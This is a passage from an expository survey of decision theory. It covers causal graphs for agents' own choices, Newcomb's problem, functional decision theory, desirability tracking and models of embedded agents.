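Observational findings apply to interventions if the outcome depends on the treatment a person gets and not on the regime. Dawid shows that this holds when the intention is uninformative, meaning that people who intended to take aspirin and people who didn't would do equally well on the same treatment. But in this example, those who intended to take aspirin would have headaches of 4.4 hours on average without it, and the others 2.6. The data can't show this difference, because nobody in the idle regime intends one thing and takes another. Dawid thinks the most convincing reason to assume that intentions are uninformative is that a randomising device chose the treatments.

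Dawid's regime indicator has no probabilities, and the person with the headache chooses its value. Dawid adds that this person's own intention need not be defined. That is reasonable for someone who has no inclination yet, but most people have one before they finish deliberating, and it has causes. In the smoking example, if people do as they intend when nobody interferes, an intention to smoke raises the probability of the gene to 63% and of cancer to 61%. Both probabilities stay the same if the person overrides the intention and abstains. Smoking therefore gives someone who knows their own intention no further evidence of the gene or cancer, and even EDT recommends smoking.

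This improves on a graph with a single variable for the choice. But a smoker who overrides an intention does so for some reason, and that reason also has causes. The graph leaves them out because no arrows point into the indicator.

### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that agents should have no probabilities for their own options, and he later included the decision itself in the causal graph. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes an act from the decision situation that causes it, which consists of all the beliefs and desires that end in an intention. He calls a graph that includes both the act and the decision situation "reflexive", because the agent using it reflects on its own deciding.

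An act's only direct cause in these graphs is a decision situation. Spohn explains why with his lost glasses. The ideal plan would be to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge. He can't follow this plan, because the location of the glasses can affect where he looks only through what he knows.

Spohn introduces his argument with a version of Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will receive $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that they intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin at noon the next day, whether or not they then drink it. If they leave the decision until noon, they have no reason to drink. But if they decide to drink before midnight, firmly enough to rule out reconsidering, that decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth far more than a few hours of health, they should decide to drink.

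He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way, with the graph

act ← decision situation → prediction

and arrows from the act and the prediction to the money. A decision to take one box makes it likely that the predictor foresaw this, so it is the better decision. Every arrow is an ordinary causal one and none runs backwards in time, which is why Spohn regards this as advice for causal decision theorists.

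Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph and reached the opposite conclusion. In Eells's graph, some unknown earlier factor influences both the decision situation and the prediction. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires, and given these, the act provides no further evidence about the earlier factor, so the agent should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision situation itself the common cause.

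The difference between the two graphs also applies to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer, by a route that didn't involve cigarettes, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so wouldn't smoke, but EDT doesn't distinguish this case from the first.

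To calculate which act is best, Spohn removes the decision situation from the graph and deletes any arrows into the present act. The decision situation is a common cause of the prediction and the act, so removing it leaves them correlated, and the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. The usual procedure would draw this arrow from the earlier event, the prediction, to the act, and the deletion would then erase it. Spohn instead always draws the arrow from the act. He describes it as a shadow of the common cause, not as backwards causation. Conditioning on the act in this smaller graph then favours taking one box, as EDT does.

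So the present act is again the variable that comes from outside, with no causes and no probability. The agent can still assign probabilities to its later acts, which are still caused by their decision situations.

Much depends on the direction of the shadow arrow. Spohn defends his choice of direction by arguing that the timing of the prediction makes no difference to the causal structure, so the arrow should be the same whether the prediction comes before or after the act. A causal theorist can answer that the timing of the decision does matter. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit to one box before the predictor acts. The dispute is about someone who hears of the boxes only after the predictor has filled them, and whose decision seems to come too late to influence their contents.

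Spohn replies that such a person may have been committed all along and only discovers this by deliberating. In the same way, people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He admits this may be the weak part of his account. It does seem weak, because the predictor can observe only a general disposition in someone who has never heard of the problem, and having a disposition isn't the same as having decided. The argument is much stronger for the toxin case, where the scientist asks for an early decision.

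Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, had already used reflexive graphs to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also concludes that one should take one box, but does so by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

### A variable for the rule behind the choice

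If the predictor reads a disposition, a graph could include that disposition directly. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does this with two-level graphs. The lower level contains ordinary variables, such as the choice and the prediction. Each of these has a mechanism on the upper level, which determines how the variable depends on its direct causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's rule for what to do in each situation it may observe. If the agent has only one decision to make, this rule is its whole policy.

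For Newcomb's problem, the graph is

act ← rule → predictor's method → prediction

with arrows from the act and the prediction to the money. Here the influence of the rule on the prediction explains why the prediction matches the act, so the graph doesn't need a vague variable for character.

There are three ways to evaluate taking one box. In this example, the predictor reads the agent's rule with 99% accuracy, and the agent starts with credence 0.5 in each of two rules, "take one box" and "take both".

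- Condition on the act. Taking one box shows that the agent has the one-box rule, so the probability of the million is 0.99. As before, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000.
- Intervene on the act. This deletes the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act is no evidence about the rule. The probability of the million is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 either way. One box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000.
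- Intervene on the rule. Both arrows out of the rule remain, so the new rule affects the act and the prediction. One box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000.

Conditioning on the act gives the same figures as intervening on the rule, but the two calculations come apart in the smoking example. Suppose that the gene influences the rule, and the rule determines whether the person smokes:

smoking ← rule ← gene → cancer

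| Calculation | Cancer if smoking | Cancer if abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Intervene on the act | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Intervene on the rule | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Intervening on the rule deletes the arrow from the gene. An agent who reasons this way takes one box and also smokes, a combination many people find more attractive than what either EDT or causal decision theory (CDT) recommends.

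The difference arises because the predictor responds to the rule, while the gene is one of the rule's causes. The intervention assumption remains, but it now applies to the rule instead of the act, so the rule's own causes (genes, upbringing or training) are left out. An insurer who used these graphs to forecast cancer would still have to keep the arrow from the gene.

### When the agent can see the prediction

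Rules matter more when the agent observes something before it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw the million inside.

An agent who sees the million and conditions on the act will take both boxes, since it already knows what is in them, and so will an agent who intervenes on the act. The predictor foresees this 99% of the time and leaves the second box empty. Before seeing the boxes, someone who always takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Someone who takes only the second box if it is full, and otherwise takes both, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

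An agent that follows the second rule must leave behind $1,000 that it can see. To get this result from the graph, the agent must evaluate rules instead of acts, and it must not condition on what it has seen. Once it has conditioned on the box being full, changing the rule cannot change what is in the box. Theorists call decision theories that ignore observations in this way "updateless".

Defenders of updateless theories point out that EDT and CDT would both recommend committing to the second rule in advance if one could. Critics can accept this and still think it strange to leave the $1,000 once the million is visible. They can say, as in the original problem, that the predictor rewards people for a disposition to choose badly.

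Making the prediction depend on the agent's rule, as MacDermott and colleagues do, also prevents a contradiction. If the predictor had to foresee the act itself, an agent could take both boxes whenever the second was full and only the second whenever it was empty. Every prediction would then be wrong, as with the lamp that does the opposite of what anyone announces. With rules, the predictor only has to predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box. It correctly predicts that this agent would take both, so it leaves the second box empty. The prediction is still correct when the agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

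### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this approach in functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. For example, suppose two copies of a program can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

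If a copy has credence $p$ that its twin will cooperate, and its own choice doesn't affect this, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $1+3p$. Defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. It makes no difference if the copy intervenes on its own rule instead. In a physical causal graph, the source code is a common cause of the two rules:

my rule ← source code → twin's rule

Changing one rule leaves the other as it was, just as pressing a wrong key on one calculator doesn't affect the calculator beside it.

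Functional decision theory uses a different graph, in which a mathematical fact is at the top. If two calculators work out 17 × 23, they both show 391 because that is the product. In the same way, both copies defect or both cooperate because of what their shared program outputs:

my act ← output of the program → twin's act

An intervention on the output changes both acts. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so each copy should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call such graphs logical-causal and use them to define functional decision theory as an updateless theory that intervenes on a logical variable. The table below compares its recommendations with those of three other theories.

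| Calculation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, second one full | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the act (CDT) | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the output, logical graph (functional) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The variable set from outside is now the output of the decision procedure, which is stranger to set than an act. The output follows mathematically from the program and its input, so if the program defects on a given input, it could not have cooperated on that input.

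The main objection is that functional decision theory has no general account of what else would change if a decision procedure's output were different. If 17 × 23 were 392, two calculators working it out would both show 392, but it is unclear whether 17 × 24 would then be 409 or still 408. Similar questions arise about other agents. A second programmer may have independently written a different program that always gives the same answers as the first. A third program may agree with the first 95% of the time. A predictor may rely on statistics about similar programs without ever having run this one. The theory needs a rule for which of these would change along with the output, and by how much.

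MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could learn what it needs to know. They contrast it with EDT, whose probabilities one can find by watching similar agents choose, and CDT, whose probabilities one can find by assigning acts to those agents at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment. One can also evaluate rules in a physical graph by assigning rules at random. No known experiment corresponds to changing a program's output everywhere at once. Editing the shared source code comes close for exact copies, but it wouldn't change the second programmer's program.

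Defenders accept that the theory is incomplete, but answer that causal theorists also rely on claims about what would have happened, and did so long before anyone had an agreed theory of them. Lewis and Dorr, for instance, disagree about what would have been different if someone had raised a hand in a deterministic world. Defenders add that in cases like the twins, the answer is clear enough to act on.

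This is a fair reply for exact copies, but it is less convincing for programs that are merely similar. For those, different answers would lead to different choices, and nothing determines which answer is right. This disagreement would affect which option is best whenever an agent dealt with others that reason somewhat as it does, whereas the disagreement between Lewis and Dorr hardly ever affects it.

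MacDermott and colleagues suggest conditioning on the rule as a substitute. This avoids the question about impossible outputs and needs only correlations, which an agent can observe. It agrees with functional decision theory about both versions of Newcomb's problem and about the twins. But if the smoking gene influences the rule, having the rule "smoke" is evidence of the gene, so an agent who conditions on the rule will abstain, as under EDT.

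### Control as a pattern in an agent's credences

In all the approaches so far, the modeller tells the agent which variable it controls. A modeller who uses Jeffrey's framework does the same by listing the propositions the agent can make true. Herrmann tries to derive this list from the agent's own credences and desires, without adding any causal arrows.

On this account, people expect to do what they learn is best. Suppose a farmer learns that the crops are dry. The farmer now finds rain more desirable, but no more probable. Watering the crops also becomes more desirable, and the farmer thinks it more probable too. An agent takes something to be under its control if the probability it gives that thing follows the thing's desirability in this way. Herrmann calls this desirability tracking.

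His main example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo. He thinks it worth fighting Apollo alone, but not Apollo and his sister Artemis together. The prophetess Phoebe may tell Hyperion truthfully what Artemis will do, or may ignore the question. If she ignores it, he will fight.

Suppose Phoebe answers half the time, whatever Artemis is going to do. If Artemis is going to join in, the probability that Hyperion stays out is only 0.5, because he may not find out. If he learns that she will join in, the probability is 1. The difference between a fact being true and the agent learning it is essential, because learning the fact allows the agent to respond to it.

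Let $E$ be a piece of news and $L(E)$ the proposition that the agent learns $E$. For complete control over a set of alternatives, each alternative $A$ must have some possible news $E$ such that

$$U(A\mid E)>U(B\mid E)\ \text{ for every other alternative } B,\qquad P(A\mid L(E))=1.$$

There must also be no news that would make $A$ the best alternative without making it certain. For the agent's default act, such as Hyperion's fighting, $E$ can be a trivial truth, from which the agent learns nothing new.

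Herrmann's test for partial control, which came up earlier, covers an agent who can only try. It weakens the second condition:

$$P(A\mid L(E))>P(A\mid E).$$

Suppose Hyperion has a bad temper, and stays out with probability 0.8 if he learns that Artemis is coming and 0.1 if Phoebe ignores him. If Artemis is coming, the probability that he stays out is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and learning that she is coming raises it to 0.8. So he passes this half of the test for being able to try to stay out, even though he may fail.

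Jeffrey's probabilistic acts can involve more than two outcomes, and making the best one more probable is then not enough. Let three outcomes be worth 10, 8 and −100, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of −2.2. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the best outcome has become more likely, but the average has fallen to −23.4. Herrmann therefore adds that learning the news must not raise the probability of any other outcome:

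$$P(B\mid L(E))\le P(B\mid E)\ \text{ for every other outcome } B.$$

He also describes a stricter version in which learning the news doesn't change the value of any outcome. The agent then improves its prospects only by changing the probabilities, and not, for example, by gaining information that will be useful again next week.

Complete control, trying and probabilistic acts all concern ordinary propositions. The agent assigns probabilities to these propositions as it does to the weather, and they can have causes, so no act comes from outside in any of these versions. The modeller still has to supply the list of things the agent might learn and the agent's credences about how it would respond to them. The account describes what control looks like to an agent that already expects to respond rationally, but it doesn't explain how deliberation produces the response.

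Certainty is a problem for Herrmann's view that an agent has no decision to make if nothing it could learn would change its preference. On this view, a parent who is certain they will pull a child out of the road would not count as having control over whether they do. Herrmann can reply that real parents are never quite certain, but it is odd for someone's control to depend on a doubt that doesn't affect what they do.

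Herrmann leaves open the more serious question of whether everything that passes the test is under the agent's control. For example, a child's father might pack an umbrella whenever he notices that she has heard a forecast of rain. Her learning the forecast makes the umbrella both more desirable and more probable, but she isn't the one who packs it.

Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. Suppose a player who follows EDT learns, before choosing, whether being predicted to take one box brings a million-dollar prize or a million-dollar debt. The player will take one box in the first case and both in the second, and a good enough predictor will have predicted this. The earlier prediction can then pass Herrmann's test for trying, so the player would count as having some control over it.

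Herrmann considers two additions that might exclude such cases. One is Ramsey's idea that agents treat their present choices as irrelevant to the past, which Herrmann thinks is far too restrictive. The other replaces the conditional probabilities in the test with causal ones, which measure how far learning the news would bring about the act. He leaves the details for later work. The second addition would probably exclude the predictor case, but the agent would then need a way to suppose that it learns something while holding other facts fixed, and Elga's proof shows how hard that is for an agent who believes in determinism.

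## Can an agent be modelled as a physical system in practice?

In most of the models so far, the agent still sets something from outside, whether an act, a rule or the output of a program. Schwarz thinks this outside element is a useful fiction. His robot represents each motor command as something it can always choose and that nothing causes. In reality, a current runs down a wire, and that current has causes and can fail.

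Schwarz gives two reasons for not replacing the fiction with the real event. People don't know enough physiology to describe the events in their own brains. Even if they did, they couldn't tell just by deliberating which of those events they could produce, so they would need a radically different way of thinking about choice. He suspects that the only correct alternative would represent agents as physical systems, which would be more accurate but come "at a great loss in tractability". He also wonders how anyone could use such a model when deliberating. He says the best people can do may be to play along with the fiction and not worry too much about the puzzles it creates.

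Several researchers have put the agent into the model anyway, and their attempts show where the costs arise.

### How big would the model be?

Suppose a robot has four commands and its world has ten states. For each command and state, a model needs the probability of each of the ten possible next states. These ten probabilities add up to 1, so nine of them determine the tenth, and the whole model has 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 free probabilities.

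Including the robot's controller in the model adds 20 internal variables that are each on or off. The controller has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 configurations, so the robot and its world have 10,485,760 joint states. The command is no longer a separate input, because the controller's configuration determines it. A table with the probability of moving from each joint state to every other would have about 110 trillion free entries.

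But nobody would write the model as a single table, because most parts of a machine affect only a few others. Suppose four of the internal variables are sensors that respond only to the state of the world, and each of the other 16 depends on three variables in the controller. Each sensor needs ten probabilities, one for each state of the world, and each of the other variables needs eight, one for each combination of its three inputs. If each variable changes independently given its inputs, the model of the physical robot has 360 + 40 + 128 = 528 free probabilities, about half as many again as the 360 needed to describe only its commands.

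The model is much harder to use than to write down. Forecasting what the robot will do in an hour may require tracking the probabilities of all 10,485,760 joint states. An ordinary computer can do that for 20 variables, but 300 variables would have more configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Schwarz's verdict is therefore too pessimistic for very simple machines, but it is right for people and for any complicated machine, unless the model can leave out most of the detail.

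### An agent inside its environment

A bigger computer wouldn't remove every difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and this creates four obstacles.

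- She has no fixed channels for what she observes and does. If the world contains a copy of her, for instance, it is unclear whether she controls one body or two.
- She is smaller than the world. Bayesian learners start with a list of complete hypotheses and rule some out, but Emmy can't store even one accurate hypothesis about everything.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, so she needs some assurance that a more intelligent successor will still pursue her goals.
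- She consists of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the world, and some of these parts may work against her. A process that she sets up to make money could start to pursue money at the expense of her other goals.

Emmy's lack of fixed channels is the most direct problem for choosing. Alexei can treat each option as an input to the game and ask what the game would do with it. Emmy's choice is another fact about her world, and she will choose only one of her options. If she knows enough about herself to predict which one, she needs another way to evaluate the options she won't choose.

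### The $5 and the $10

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that may take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent already knows that it will take the $5, its probability of taking the $10 is zero. Evidential decision theory (EDT) then can't assign the $10 a value, because conditioning on taking it means dividing zero by zero.

An agent that uses logic instead of probabilities can do even worse. One example is a program that has access to its own code and the code of its world. The world pays out whatever amount the program takes. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if the program takes $5 it gets $x$, and if it takes $10 it gets $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the $10.

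Surprisingly, the program will find such a proof if it searches for long enough. Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
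4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The program's own logic can prove this by going through the first three steps.
5. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that a system that can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. With $\Box$ for "has a proof", this is $\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$.
6. So $P$ does have a proof, and the program takes the $5.

The program makes no logical mistake, and more computing time won't help it. Unlike the lamp in the earlier example, which made every announced prediction false, the program makes the conclusion of its proof true by choosing badly. Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly, since the program takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. If a program instead acts on the first proof it finds about both options, its choice depends on its search order.

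People don't reason like this. They don't think "if I took the $10, I would get nothing" is true merely because they aren't going to take it. The example still matters because the program makes a bad choice despite having a complete and accurate description of itself and its world. Besides that description, it needs a rule for supposing that it does something the description rules out, and Schwarz's fiction provides one. If the program treats "take the $10" as an input to the world's code and ignores where the input comes from, it will calculate that the $10 is worth $10, so the less accurate model leads to a better choice here.

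Giving the $10 option a small nonzero probability avoids the division by zero, but the result can still be wrong. Suppose the agent believes that it would take the $10 only if one of its circuits failed, and that such a failure would make it drop the money nine times out of ten. Conditional on taking the $10, it expects to keep only $1 on average, so it takes the $5.

### A series of choices

Physical agents also make many choices and learn between them. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) models this with a hidden state that influences both what the agent does and what it observes. For example, looking at pictures of cats may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

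Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed so far, $a$ its next choice, $e$ its next observation, $s$ the hidden state and $\pi$ its policy for the rest of its life. There are two ways to extend EDT. An action-evidential agent predicts the next observation with $P(e\mid h,a)$, so it conditions only on its next choice. A policy-evidential agent uses $P(e\mid h,\pi)$, which also conditions on what it would do later. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) uses

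$$P(e\mid h,do(a))=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,P(e\mid s,h,a).$$

There is only one causal version, because planning to intervene later gives the agent no evidence about its next observation. The history $h$ includes the agent's past choices, so even the causal agent treats those choices, but not its current one, as evidence about the hidden state.

The two evidential agents disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten that it can stroke. Suppose 30% of people have the parasite, 80% of them and 20% of everyone else would stroke a kitten, and the chance of meeting one is 1/2. An action-evidential agent keeps its credence in having the parasite at 0.30 until it meets a kitten. A policy-evidential agent that plans not to stroke any kitten lowers the credence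 immediately to

$$\frac{0.3\times(1-0.5\times0.8)}{0.3\times(1-0.5\times0.8)+0.7\times(1-0.5\times0.2)}\approx0.22,$$

although it hasn't met a kitten and may never do so. In the version that Everitt and colleagues worked out, this change is enough to make the agent skip the doctor.

They also add a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor acts, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Without the contract, a causal agent facing a predictor that is 99% accurate takes both boxes and expects $11,000. With the contract, taking one box is better by $1,000, so the predictor will probably foresee that choice. The agent then expects $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, so it signs. An evidential agent takes one box without the contract and keeps the $300,000.

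| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a contract | Don't sign, one box | Don't sign, one box | Sign, one box |
| The parasite | See the doctor, don't stroke | Don't see the doctor, don't stroke | See the doctor, stroke |

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility it brings, so they think EDT does badly in the toxoplasmosis problem, where the agent chooses whether to pet a kitten, and CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem, where the agent chooses whether to take one box or two.

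The causal agent's choice also depends on how the modeller describes chance. In Newcomb's problem, the modeller can treat the contents of the opaque box as the hidden state, or can use only one hidden state and have the million turn up with probability 0.99 for agents that take one box and 0.01 for agents that take both. Records of choices and payouts would look the same under either model, and EDT recommends one box under both. CDT recommends both boxes under the first model and one box under the second. Everitt and colleagues say there is no known general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

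They also concede that their agents aren't "fully physicalistic", because the agents don't model themselves as part of their environment. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, for example, these causal graphs leave out the logical connection between the two choices, which functional decision theory is meant to capture.

### An agent that predicts its own choices

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian agent that considers different universes, rather than just different environments it might be in, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. Each universe assigns probabilities to the agent's own choices as well as to its observations. The agent's overall forecast, $\rho$, is the average of the universes' predictions, weighted by its credence in each. After each step, the agent updates its credences on both what it did and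 what it saw.

To decide, the agent keeps the part of the forecast that says what it will observe after each choice, and replaces the part about its own choices with a policy $\pi$. If $h_k$ is everything before step $k$, the probability of a history under $\pi$ is

$$\rho^{\pi}(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\rho(e_k\mid h_k,a_k).$$

A policy is an embedded best response if, after every possible history, no other policy has a higher expected reward according to $\rho^{\pi}$. Later rewards $r_k$ count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

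$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}r_k\ \Big|\ h_t\Big].$$

This is Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential theory, with a forecast that includes the agent's uncertainty about itself. $\rho$ must give every option a nonzero probability to avoid division by zero.

The theory can lead identical agents to cooperate even if they don't know at first that they are identical. Suppose two copies play a repeated game in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about the present round. Let $\beta$ be an agent's credence that the other is a copy, and $q$ the probability that the other will cooperate if it isn't. Cooperating is worth $2\beta+2(1-\beta)q$ and defecting is worth $1+2(1-\beta)q$, so cooperating is better when $\beta$ is above 1/2.

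A copy always makes the same choice as the agent. Suppose $\beta$ starts at 0.1 and an unrelated program has an even chance of matching the agent's choice in each of the first few rounds. The agents start by defecting, and their credences change as follows.

| Matching rounds so far | Credence that the other is a copy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | Defect |
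| 3 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents cooperate forever once they start, but whether they start depends on their initial credences. If an unrelated program has a 1% chance of being one that responds to defection by defecting forever, the agents' initial credence that they are facing a copy must be above about 1%, or they will never stop defecting.

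Their more general results require a "grain of truth", meaning the agent gives the true universe some positive weight from the start. If it does, its predictions of its own choices and its observations converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games, groups of these agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent does what is best given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If an agent's initial credences treat its policy and its environment as independent, so that its own choices are not evidence about its surroundings, it behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

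But these results don't guarantee that an agent has accurate beliefs about options it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian agent may believe that any change of policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. An embedded agent could take the $5 forever because it expects nothing from the $10, even though all its predictions about what actually happens are correct.

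A grain of truth is also hard to provide. Suppose two agents are learning about each other. If one adds the other's policy to its list of hypotheses, its own best policy may change, so the other has to add the new policy to its list, and so on. The lists therefore need to include the policies of agents that use those same lists.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised learner, can't meet this requirement. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. But no program can compute AIXI's choices, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. Earlier researchers solved this problem for ordinary Bayesian agents with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. Some reflective oracles are limit computable: a program can produce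 guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents and prove that an alternative, called a reflective universal inductor, exists.

A robot with a deadline can't use either one to decide. But the difficulty comes from considering every computable universe, and an agent with only a few hypotheses can decide using arithmetic, as in the repeated game. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that needs less computation because it plans only one step ahead and relies on a forecast of its own behaviour for later steps. They show that, under additional assumptions, this agent eventually chooses as well as one that plans its whole future.

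### Where does the agent end?

The embedded Bayesian agent still receives observations and makes choices through fixed channels. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead start with only an environment and look for an agent within it. Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to simulate any computer program, so it can simulate an agent. Some cells store the agent's memory, and others serve as its inputs and outputs.

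Predicting how a block of cells will change requires knowing the cells around it as well as those in it. To predict a 10 × 10 block one step ahead, one must know 12² − 10² = 44 surrounding cells. For ten steps ahead, the number is 30² − 10² = 800, eight times as many as the block contains.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the usual division between agent and environment reappears if, for some number of steps, the boundary of the agent's memory consists exactly of its input cells. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with a memory, and everything else forms a partially observable MDP, whose full state the agent can't see. Someone modelling the agent's situation then doesn't have to follow every cell.

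The condition requires that nothing reaches the memory except through the inputs. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and one could crash into the cells that store the agent's memory. A blow to the head or an anaesthetic can do the same to a person. In these cases the ordinary model leaves out something that affects how the agent chooses.

They also show that the size of an agent's memory limits its behaviour, so there are always some behaviours it can't produce. They propose that agents should seek "interactivity", meaning behaviour that is complex but that the agent's past helps to predict. They measure it as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. To maximise a practical approximation of this quantity, an agent must keep learning.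 In an experiment where agents observed only their own outputs, networks built entirely from linear layers sustained their interactivity, while standard nonlinear networks did not.

This account gives the agent a physical location and a limited memory, which the embedded Bayesian agent lacks. Interactivity measures how well an agent keeps adapting, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should take $5 or $10. The account describes the agent as a physical system by treating its choices as outputs of a mechanism, and it offers no other way to choose in place of comparing options.

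### When does a physical system have beliefs and goals?

Someone with a complete physical description of a machine could try to translate that description into the language of decision theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having beliefs and desires if this improves predictions of its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, instead test whether a particular set of beliefs and goals is consistent with how the system works.

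Biehl and Virgo interpret each internal state of a machine as a probability distribution over states of an imagined world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state's distribution is exactly the one Bayes' theorem gives. If the machine's outputs are also best given those beliefs and some goal, they count the machine together with the interpretation as an agent.

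A simple counter can pass this test. Suppose it goes up by one when its input is heads and down by one when its input is tails. One can interpret it as trying to work out which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time and one that does so 1/4 of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first coin, so if the two coins start out equally likely, a reading of $d$ represents a credence of

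$$\frac{3^d}{1+3^d}$$

that it is the first coin. This is 0.5 at zero, 0.75 at one and 0.9 at two. If the counter also displays "first coin" when its reading is above zero and "second coin" otherwise, it behaves exactly as an agent would if its goal were to guess the coin.

The interpretation isn't unique, because the counter is equally consistent with coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time. A reading of two would then represent a credence of only 0.69. The test also doesn't require a coin, so the beliefs would be consistent even if a child were pressing the buttons. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), an earlier paper in the same line of work, even constructs systems whose supposed beliefs are wrong about the world's causal structure.

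This makes Schwarz's fiction more precise. A robot's internal states can consistently represent its commands as uncaused, although the commands do have causes. Anyone with a full physical description of the robot could check this, so the robot's workings at least constrain the fiction. But consistency can't show that the robot's choices are independent of their surroundings, because checking for it means examining only the robot.

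The test is also very strict. If the counter only has enough memory to reach three, another head leaves it at three, which represents a credence of 0.964. The interpretation then fails, because Bayes' theorem requires 0.988. Biehl and Virgo exclude approximate reasoners for simplicity, but people and most machines are approximate reasoners at best. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) continues this work on attributing goals and beliefs to physical processes.

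### When can a model leave out the details?

An interpretation can assign the same beliefs to many physical states. If the counter stored the numbers of heads and tails separately, seven heads and five tails would represent the same credence as two heads and no tails. Grouping physical states this way, called coarse-graining, could make a physical model small enough to use.

A coarse-grained model is exact if, for every command, all the states in a group have the same probability of leading to each other group. In the robot example, suppose that the next state of the world depends only on its present state and the command. One can then group all 1,048,576 configurations of the controller together for each state of the world and treat the command as an input. This recovers the original model, with its 360 free probabilities, and that model describes the effects of the commands correctly.

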